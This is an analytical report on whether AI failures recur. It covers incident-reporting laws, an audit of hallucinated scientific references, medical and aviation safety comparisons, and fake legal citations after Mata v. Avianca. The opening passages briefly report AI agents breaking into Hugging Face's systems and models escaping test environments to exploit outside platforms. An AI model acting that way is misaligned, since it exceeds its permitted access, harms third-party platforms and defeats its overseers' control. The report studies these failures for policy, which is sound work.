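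The law also sets a high threshold. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and late amendments removed several kinds of incident that did no actual harm. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state said the event did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A low official incident count would therefore be weak evidence that such break-ins are rare.

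The public cannot get the individual reports through records requests, and even the versions for legislators may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual summary, due on January 1, 2027, will contain anonymised and aggregated information. Unless it gives more detail than the law requires, readers will not be able to tell whether two incidents came from the same company, so they can't use it to test whether a company learned from the first.

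California's rules for reporting AI incidents may soon change. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office published recommendations that include wider incident reporting. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If legislators widen the definition of a reportable incident, the official count will probably jump immediately, and researchers should start a new data series from the date of the change.

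New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its reporting rules, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), require the same four pieces of information as California's but allow only 72 hours to report. They also exempt the reports from public records law, and the first annual summary is not due until January 2028. The state has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

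The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to one person's health and breaches of fundamental rights. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it postponed them to August 2, 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on sale before the 2027 date will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. The record could therefore omit the oldest systems, which have had the most time to repeat a failure.

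### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one failure without relying on anyone to report it. They searched 2.5 million scientific papers from January 2020 to August 2025 for references to nonexistent works. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post papers before a journal has reviewed them, and from a 10% sample of recent journal papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

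A program first looked up every reference's title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references that were probably not to academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the remaining titles more carefully and searching again cut this to 1.54%. The researchers searched for the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or consistent signs that several papers had cited it.

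A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, since some works are missing from the catalogues and some titles come out garbled. The researchers therefore estimate how many references are fake without deciding which ones. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treat that level as the normal rate of error and attribute only the excess to hallucination. For example, if 1% of references were unmatched before and 1.4% of a million references are unmatched now, they would attribute 4,000 of the 14,000 unmatched references to hallucination.

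The collection is so large that wrongly flagging one real reference in a thousand as fake would produce about 111,000 false positives across the audit, nearly as many as the number of fakes the researchers estimate for 2025. These errors cancel out in a comparison with the earlier period as long as their rate stays the same.

| Collection | Main fields | References checked | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
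|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, while PubMed Central has the most hallucinated references because it is so large (its monthly figure appears to cover the whole archive, not only the sample). The steepest rise began in mid-2024. The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trends to August continued until December. The researchers think this estimate is too low, partly because their matching allows for spelling and formatting errors. Li and colleagues found only 56 hallucination incidents in two whole databases, so the press must be reporting a tiny share.

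Hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched grew by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion unmatched grew by 3.6, so a few reckless authors can't explain the pattern. Less experienced researchers account for more than their share. On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors on similar papers. Many of them may be making this mistake for the first time, but the audit does not follow individuals, so it does not show who is a repeat offender.

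The audit measures invented references as a share of all references, not of those a language model suggested. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of their citations, depending on the model and the task. The audit doesn't show whether models improved, because the rate in published papers can still rise if newer models invent fewer references but many more scientists rely on them. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates of invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The audit is better evidence about science as a profession, which had long known that chatbots invent references and was still letting more of them into published papers.

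Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many fake references existing checks catch. About 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Prestigious journals also published hallucinated references. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by prestige and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

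The method depends on the normal error rate staying the same. If scientists began to cite more obscure works after 2022, some of the excess would come from real references. The method probably also undercounts fakes, because fake references increasingly appear in Google Scholar after other papers cite them, and a fake that several papers share could pass the last search as real. The audit also misses citations of real papers that do not support the claim, which the researchers believe are more common than invented titles.

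### Starting from the failures that came back

People know about invented court citations, hijacked browser agents and cars that hit parked fire engines partly because these failures kept happening. A study that starts from such cases can describe how failures recur, but it can't estimate how often. Suppose 100 types of failure make the news in one year and 20 of them happen again. A researcher who draws cases only from those 20 will find a recurrence rate of 100%, however many cases the study includes, when the true rate is 20%.

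Google found that 41% of the zero-days of 2022 were variants of older flaws, but this figure doesn't measure the share of old flaws that came back. Measuring that would require starting from all the flaws that were already public, including the many that never led to another attack.

To estimate how often failures recur, a researcher would select incidents from when they were first publicized, without regard to what happened afterwards, follow each for the same length of time, and count how many recurred. The researcher should also record how much each product is still used, because a withdrawn product cannot fail again even if nobody has fixed it. Judging remedies also requires data on the failures that never recurred. If a remedy works nine times out of ten, a study of only recurring failures will include just the one case where it didn't work, and the remedy will look useless.

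## How do aviation and medicine use repeat events?

Medicine and aviation both treat some repeated failures as evidence about learning. Health services name certain failures in advance and count them. Aviation authorities investigate individual accidents, then track whether anyone acts on the findings.

### Fatal spinal injections

Medicine's approach to repeat events owes a good deal to one rare mistake, injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spine. Vincristine can be very effective against leukaemia when injected into a vein, but it can kill if injected into the spine. In the Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000), an expert group on Britain's National Health Service (NHS) counted 13 cases since 1985 in which staff had injected the spine with a drug meant for a vein. Twelve involved vincristine or a closely related drug, and at least ten of those patients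 died.

In nearly all the cases, the patient was due to have one drug injected into the spine and another into a vein, and staff confused the two or injected both into the spine. Manufacturers already printed prominent warnings on the packaging. After a case in London in 1997, the doctors faced manslaughter charges, which prosecutors eventually dropped, and the press covered the story widely. Another death was reported the following year.

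The three premises of the argument from recurrence hold here about as well as they ever do: hospitals had ample warning of the danger, they could have prevented the error, and it was the same error each time. The expert group concluded that the NHS as a whole was not good at learning and wrote that similar serious failures should not recur in a service that works well.

In the group's reconstruction of a boy's death in 1997, the cancer ward had no free bed, so the boy went to a ward without specialist nurses. His two drugs arrived there together, against a hospital rule that nobody had told the ward about, and the housekeeper who carried them told staff that both were for the operating theatre. The group did not conclude that staff were indifferent, and it calls this kind of failure passive learning, in which an organisation identifies a lesson but does not put it into practice. An organisation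 can therefore know about a failure, be able to prevent it and still repeat it even when its staff are motivated, because the people looking after the patient do not know the rule.

The NHS kept no central record of these errors, so there may have been more than 13. The group also had no figure for how many such injections hospitals gave, so it could not calculate a failure rate. The missing rate matters less than usual here because the group argued only that an avoidable error kept happening, not that it was becoming more common.

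The error recurred within a year, in January 2001, when staff at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of a teenager, Wayne Jowett, who died. *Not again*, a commentary on the case, points out that England's chief medical officer had singled out this error as one to eliminate completely. *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (Toft, 2001) attributed the death to a failure of the hospital's whole system of people and technology.

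New guidance in November 2001 gave hospital trusts until the end of December to confirm that they complied. According to the Chief Medical Officer's *CMO Annual Report 2004*, 32 trusts (21%) still did not comply in March 2002, and the last did not do so until the summer of 2003. Noble and Donaldson, in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, call the mistaken intrathecal injection of vincristine a classic systems error that had gone unsolved for nearly 40 years. Donaldson had chaired the expert group.

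### Counting failures that should never happen

Jowett's death also influenced the NHS's list of "never events", according to a summary of *Death of teenager from a drug error a decade ago* (2012). The NHS introduced the list in 2009. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines a never event as "wholly preventable" because national guidance offers strong barriers that every healthcare provider should have put in place. One such barrier is a connector designed to stop staff from attaching a syringe to the wrong line.

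This definition includes two of the three premises. National guidance means hospitals should have known of the danger, and a strong barrier means they could have prevented the harm. If the definition is accurate, every never event shows that a hospital failed to apply a known remedy.

Healthcare providers in England recorded 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026, according to provisional figures from NHS England (2026). These included 166 wrong-site surgeries, 121 objects left in patients after a procedure and 50 wrong implants. Staff gave a drug by the wrong route 17 times, but none of those drugs went into the spine, so the vincristine error may have become very rare.

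Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) report in *Never Events* that the total for 2023/24 was 370. The 9% increase could easily be due to chance. Assuming hospitals treated the same number of patients in both years, the 95% interval for the rate ratio is 0.95 to 1.25. For April to June 2026, NHS England (2026) counted 93 never events, compared with 102 in the same months of 2025. But hospitals had begun reporting never events through a second system in the meantime, and analysts had to remove 14 duplicates.

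NHS England cites two reports, by the Care Quality Commission in 2018 and the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2021, which found the barriers too weak for some types of never event. In April 2021 the NHS stopped counting the removal of a wrong tooth as a never event. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* accepts that the available barriers could not always prevent this mistake, because patients differ in how many teeth they have and where. The change would lower the count of never events even if dentists made as many mistakes as before.

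NHS England then asked whether to keep the list. Of the 854 people and organisations that responded, only 8% wanted no change, 18% wanted to abolish the list, and 26% wanted to limit it to failures that have strong barriers against them, according to NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*. The other 48% preferred a new system in which events need not be wholly preventable. NHS England has chosen to explore that option.

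A shorter list would test learning better, because each case on it would show that a hospital had not used a barrier that works. A broader list could include failures that matter more to patients, but a repeat would no longer show that anyone had neglected such a barrier. NHS England has good reasons to prefer the broader list, because respondents thought the current label encouraged blame, and staff who fear blame may not report their mistakes.

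### Sentinel events and wrong-site surgery

The closest American equivalent is the "sentinel event", the Joint Commission's term for a patient safety event that causes death or serious harm, or that requires treatment to keep the patient alive. The Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded between 800 and 1,000 a year from 2010 to 2020, then 1,208 in 2021 and 1,441 in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Most common sentinel events in first half of 2023*). In 2024 it recorded 1,575, almost half of them falls (Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024*).

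These figures are weak evidence of whether care became more dangerous. Hospitals submitted 96% of the reports in 2023 voluntarily, according to the Joint Commission's *Now available*, and the commission has warned against inferring trends because it hears of only a small share of cases. In January 2026 it aligned its definition with a separate list of 28 serious events (Jacobs, 2026), so later totals may not be comparable with earlier ones.

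Neither country's official count can show whether the rate of wrong-site surgery fell after surgical checklists became mandatory, because neither includes the number of operations. The rate would otherwise be a good test of a remedy, because surgical teams use the checklists to confirm the patient, the procedure and the site before they operate. Both counts show that wrong-site surgeries still happen. US hospitals reported 127 wrong surgeries in 2024, 13% more than the year before, and 68% of them involved the wrong site, according to Danford (2025), in *Patient falls, wrong surgeries, care delays lead rise in sentinel events*.

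One reason checklists have not eliminated wrong-site errors may be that some happen before the check. Of the 166 wrong-site cases in England in 2025/26, 38 were anaesthetic blocks and 30 were injections, while only six were incisions. An anaesthetist usually gives a block before the surgeon starts, so a check just before the first cut is too late to prevent a wrong-site block. The NHS counts all these cases as one failure type, although they may need different remedies.

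### How aviation follows up its accidents

The NHS expert group admired how aviation reports accidents and incidents. Under an international convention, countries investigate accidents and serious incidents and share the reports. A mandatory scheme covers lesser events, and crews can also report human errors in confidence to an independent body. British Airways promised not to pursue staff for honest mistakes. For each fatal accident, the system received reports of about 10 accidents, 30 serious incidents and 600 lesser incidents, so the industry could learn mostly from events that had not become disasters.

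Collecting reports was not enough to reveal trends. In 1989 British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations, and one of its safety managers told the group that searching them would have taken a very large staff.

In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order changes. It addresses each safety recommendation to a named recipient, classes the response as acceptable or unacceptable while the recommendation is open, and grades the outcome again when it closes the recommendation. Its recommendations to Tesla went through the same system. With these grades, people can judge learning without waiting for another accident. If one happens while a recommendation is open with an unacceptable response, there is already a record that the recipient knew of the danger and what the board thought would reduce it.

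The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can compel changes through legally binding airworthiness directives. Airlines may not fly an aircraft that does not comply with them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a binding directive works only if the regulator chooses an adequate remedy. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

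On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a control program called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of fault. The directive was an interim remedy, and the FAA had decided that the permanent one would be a redesign of MCAS. It later estimated that Boeing would have the redesign ready by July 2019.

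In December 2018 the FAA calculated the risk of letting the 737 MAX keep flying. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA predicted that if nobody fixed MCAS, even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over about 30 years. The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, and it allowed the flights to continue.

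The prediction of 15 crashes implied only a small risk in the few months before the fix, so it was a weaker case for grounding the fleet at once than it sounds. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated roughly 130 aircraft-years. If every aircraft-year is equally risky, the chance of another crash in that time was a little over 1%.

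The second crash was therefore either very bad luck or a sign that the assumption about pilots was wrong. A wrong assumption is much more plausible. One of Boeing's own test pilots had reacted too slowly to the same fault in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about this. If half of pilots failed to respond correctly, and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of a second crash in those months would have been nearly 50%.

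This case comes close to satisfying all three premises. Both crashes involved the same software, and the FAA could have grounded the fleet after the first. The agency's administrator told Congress that it had not really known the root cause of the first crash, but later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's response. In February 2019, FAA officials still described the Lion Air crash to two committee leaders as a "one-off".

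Still, the FAA had identified the cause and expected a permanent fix within months. Its main mistake was to rely on pilots in the meantime instead of grounding the fleet. Grounding would have been equivalent to the pause that Austin's school district requested from Waymo.

### Do organisations usually learn from failure?

Two crashes cannot show how organisations normally respond to failure, so researchers have looked for statistical patterns across many accidents. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,781 observations that each covered one airline in one year. They compared each airline's rate of accidents and incidents with its record over the previous three years, allowing for factors such as its size, age and profits.

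The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. Each additional recent event was associated with a later rate only about 0.04 lower. The variety of causes mattered more. When the causes of an airline's past events were one standard deviation more varied, its later rate was 1.66 events lower, or about 40% of the average.

Haunschild and Sullivan think varied failures force airlines to look for underlying causes. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that its emphasis on punctual departures had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry.

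They also sorted causes into 23 types and tested whether past events of one type reduced later events of that type. They found no reduction in the full sample. Among events with a single cause, however, each earlier event was associated with about 16% fewer later events of the same type. An airline could therefore become safer overall while a particular cause kept recurring, and counting repeats of that cause would miss the improvement.

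Other studies disagree about whether failure teaches more than success. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010), a study of orbital launches, found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes. Knowledge gained from success also faded sooner, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In KC, Staats and Gino (2013), however, heart surgeons seemed to learn more from their own successes than from their own failures. Both studies estimated how the chance of failure changed as past successes and failures accumulated.

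Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, show that this method can find learning where there is none. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. In their example, the method indicated that each past failure reduced the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 1%. Close to half of their simulations gave statistically significant results, when only 5% should have.

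The problem comes from the running totals. The number of past successes keeps rising between failures, so it is highest when the next failure occurs. The method therefore associates past successes with a higher chance of failure. It compensates by associating past failures with a lower chance, which looks like learning.

Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launch or heart surgery data, so those findings could still be right. They say the airline study has a similar design, but their criticism probably applies less to its main result, which concerns the variety of causes. They used a different method to study how the outcome of one liver transplant affected the next few, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation made another failure more likely.

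Learning is hard to detect even in transplant surgery, where teams have excellent records and strong reasons to improve. A repeated AI failure is therefore weak evidence that AI companies are unusually bad at learning.

### What AI can borrow

Aviation researchers can calculate failure rates because airlines record every departure, but the new AI reporting laws in the US do not require any measure of use. The FAA could also estimate risk over 30 years because it expected the same aircraft design to fly for that long. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in one year, so a repeated failure may come from a system that did not exist at the time of the first case. However, a software company can repair every copy quickly. Waymo repaired its last car eight weeks after the first school bus event it knew of, while the FAA expected Boeing's fix to take about nine months from the first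 crash. A long series of repeats is therefore harder to excuse in AI than in aviation if the fault has a known fix.

The biggest gap is in independent investigation. The NTSB can demand evidence from a company and publish its findings, as it did after the Austin school bus incident. No independent body with such powers establishes the cause of most chatbot failures. The new laws require short reports from developers, but these are a poor substitute for an investigation.

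The NTSB's system of grading responses to its recommendations would be easier to copy, since it works without any power to enforce them. A public body or a research group could send recommendations to AI companies and publish a grade for each response. Companies might not reply, as most did not when the AI Incident Database tried to collect their responses, but the grades would show which ones had not.

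A list of never events for AI would be useful only for failures that have a strong barrier. Warning lawyers that chatbots invent cases is like printing a warning on a packet of vincristine, because both warnings work only if a busy person reads them and acts on them. A court filing system that rejected any citation it could not find would be closer to the special connector that keeps a syringe of vincristine from fitting a spinal needle.

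## Have invented legal citations kept appearing in court since 2023?

*Mata v. Avianca* was a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers had little access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and had misled the court. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

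In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian recalls spending that night of a beach holiday refreshing two legal databases while waiting for the ruling. Some people expected the publicity to prevent more cases. Willison, a software developer, hoped in a 2023 blog post that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes, but two years later called that assumption naive (*AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025).

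*Mata* was the first famous case, but others came before it. In April 2023 a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and in May an Australian appeal court found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities. Few lawyers elsewhere would have heard of either case, so *Mata* is a fairer starting point for the count.

### What the records count

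The main record of later cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. He had noticed how little data there was on hallucinations while teaching a class about the limits of language models in law. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. The database contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026.

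A case qualifies only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so the total is much larger than the number of punishments.

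The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It covers the United States best because American court records are easier to search.

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a similar list for the UK with looser criteria for inclusion. In February 2025, Lee knew of two or three British cases. By late October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 entries. They include confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, as well as related incidents of false citation, and Lee warns that an entry is not proof that anyone used AI. The total also includes research entries, which may not all be separate judgments.

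The headline "100 British cases" is therefore misleading. If a quarter of the entries were only suspicions, it would overstate the number of confirmed cases by a third. A false citation does not prove that someone used AI, because people invented citations before chatbots existed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions one that an American court dealt with in 2009. But counting only proven cases would leave out anyone who used a chatbot and did not admit it. Charlotin's stricter list also depends on inference, since more than half of its entries on US lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied".

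### Did the number fall in 2026?

The database grew very quickly at first. A French news article put the total at 160 in July 2025, and by May 17, 2026 it was 1,455. Social Science Space called the growth during 2025 an explosion. The quarterly figures for 2026, as they stood on November 23, look very different:

| Period in 2026 | Recorded cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
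| July to September | 376 |
| October 1 to late November | 117 |

If people used AI for the same number of filings in the first and third quarters, the rate ratio is 376/462, or about 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.93. A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. AI use probably grew, in which case the recorded rate fell further. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

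However, the interval doesn't account for recording delay, which appears to be long. Around the end of May 2026, two months after the first quarter ended, Charlotin told Scientific American that the list had reached a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). The first quarter's count has since risen to 462. The third quarter ended about two months ago, and its count of 376 looks similar to the first quarter's at the same age, so it may rise by a similar amount.

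The database's totals suggest the same thing. Subtracting the four 2026 figures from 2,334 leaves 944 cases from earlier years. If the quarterly figures are based on ruling dates, and second-quarter rulings were evenly spread, courts had decided about 1,630 of the currently listed cases by May 17. The list had only 1,455 cases then, so Charlotin must have added about 175 later. The gap between the first and third quarters is only 86 cases, so late additions could easily close it. That isn't certain, because some of the 175 were probably rulings from 2025.

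The rapid growth has therefore ended, but the decline may be partly or wholly due to delays in adding cases to the database. The fourth quarter's count of 117 is too recent to mean much. Anyone who saves a copy of the database each month could check whether the decline is real by comparing each quarter's count the same number of months after the quarter ended.

### Better models

Charlotin thinks the decline is real and attributes most of it to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on eight models, each of which had at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

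The older GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate dropped to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. That seems too strong, because even GPT-5.1's rate is about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, and a rise between two models does not rule out a fall in 2026 models, so Charlotin could still be right about this year.

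The test does show why better models did not prevent the surge of 2025. Suppose a brief has ten citations, each with the same independent chance of being fake. The chance that at least one is fake is about 12% if the rate per citation is 1.23%, and 49% if it is 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Recorded cases of fake citations multiplied when models were already much more reliable than GPT-3.5, so wider use or more vigilant judges must have outweighed the improvement.

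*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that search a collection of real legal texts before answering, using European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system, 20% of answers about data protection and 8% of answers about the civil code had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. In the worst, nearly half did. The systems used models that are no longer the latest. An unsupported claim about a real law is also a different error from an invented case, and a judge is less likely to spot it.

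### Better checking, or subtler errors?

Lawyers can now check citations more easily. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has a free tool that looks up a citation and shows the case if it exists. Its version for software developers checks every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million citations. According to UNC Law Library, one state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. These measures may have helped in 2026. But the developers' version has been available since 2024 and did not stop the surge of 2025, probably because the lawyers who would have benefited most never used it.

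A lookup tool cannot catch misquotations or misreadings, so some checkers also read the cited decisions. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search for them. An agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including most of the misquotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. About six in ten of the passages it flagged were false alarms. That share would be higher in ordinary briefs, which have fewer errors than these excerpts, and a busy lawyer might start to ignore the flags.

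If lawyers check only that a case exists, misquotations and misreadings will make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Recent cases fit this pattern. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that in October 2026, justices of West Virginia's supreme court questioned a lawyer about misquotes as well as fabrications. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

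A few examples do not establish a trend, and subtle errors are not new. The entry for *Mata* in Charlotin's database lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Whether a misquotation is the same failure as an invented citation depends on how incidents are grouped. The database includes both, so a shift from invented citations to misquotations would not lower its total if courts noticed both equally often. But courts probably notice misquotations less often, because they are harder to spot, so the total could fall even if AI misled courts just as often. The database records the type of each error, so a researcher could at least test whether the mix has changed.

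### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted the entries in the database's downloadable file on October 12, 2026. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, with one entry in both groups. The remaining 20 or so involved others, such as experts and judges.

These groups are different kinds of learners. Courts have observed that people without lawyers are often unaware that AI can invent cases. Checking is also harder for them, because commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Canada has a free national database, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably say that verifying a case takes a simple search, but American courts can't assume that. Free tools have made it easier to check whether a case exists, but only for people who know to check. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison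 (2025), calls it a scandal that so many people who can't afford a lawyer have harmed their own cases by relying on AI tools.

Lawyers have much less excuse, because they have a professional duty to check what they sign and *Mata* was news throughout their profession. Even so, the entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than twice the total for 2025. This is consistent with the plateau in the quarterly figures, because the database was still growing fast in the autumn of 2025 and the early months of that year added few cases to its total. Yearly totals cannot show whether any decline during 2026 included cases involving lawyers.

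The surge shows that the lesson of *Mata* did not reach everyone in the profession who needed it, but not that the lawyers who followed the story ignored it.

Some lawyers may also have learned too narrow a lesson. Only 117 of the 587 entries name the tool the lawyer used. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mention products made for lawyers. A lawyer who concluded from *Mata* that ChatGPT was unsafe for research might have switched to one of these products and trusted it. In *Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool from the company behind the legal database Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool.

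### Lawyers who did it again

The strongest evidence of a failure to learn comes from people who repeated the mistake after a court had caught them. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court punished a lawyer whose briefs cited numerous nonexistent cases. After learning that one filing contained a made-up precedent, the lawyer promised that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Another American lawyer was sanctioned that week for filing more hallucinated material after a warning. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that in June, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

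These lawyers are the clearest examples in the series, but the press has described only a handful of them. Most of the 587 entries probably involve a lawyer caught for the first time, although the published counts do not separate first offences from later ones.

Judges have responded with heavier penalties. In 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." The largest sum in the database for a US lawyer is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that someone had deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, and it called this a cover-up. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also required their firm to certify its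 filings for two years.

Typical penalties have changed much less. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 158 record a sum of more than a dollar, including fines and opponents' legal fees. The median of those sums is $3,000, less than the *Mata* lawyers had to pay three years earlier. Only 116 entries record a professional sanction. Some severe penalties also came before 2026. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. The lawyer had discovered the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern.

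Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest immediately. Such penalties may teach lawyers to confess quickly, which is useful but does not prevent the first mistake. It is hard to tell whether sanctions prevent mistakes at all, because cases multiplied while courts were imposing sanctions, but AI use was growing too, and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without sanctions.

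### Why a warning is not enough

Experiments help explain why people who know that AI makes mistakes still fail to check its work. Researchers at Boston University warned students about ChatGPT's inaccurate summaries of academic sources and its trouble with complex mathematics before asking them to complete tasks with it. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify the chatbot's work on that task. The mathematics warning had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said they ran out of time under limits the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

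The warning worked on the task closer to legal research. *Mata* may therefore have made many lawyers more careful, while those who were short of time or trusted their tool carried on as before. Lawyers have told judges that they lacked time to check AI-generated citations. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "awareness alone isn't enough" and that competing pressures had overridden the warning.

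Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how far people defer to AI when it is wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 participants at the Wharton School answered reasoning questions adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had given hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

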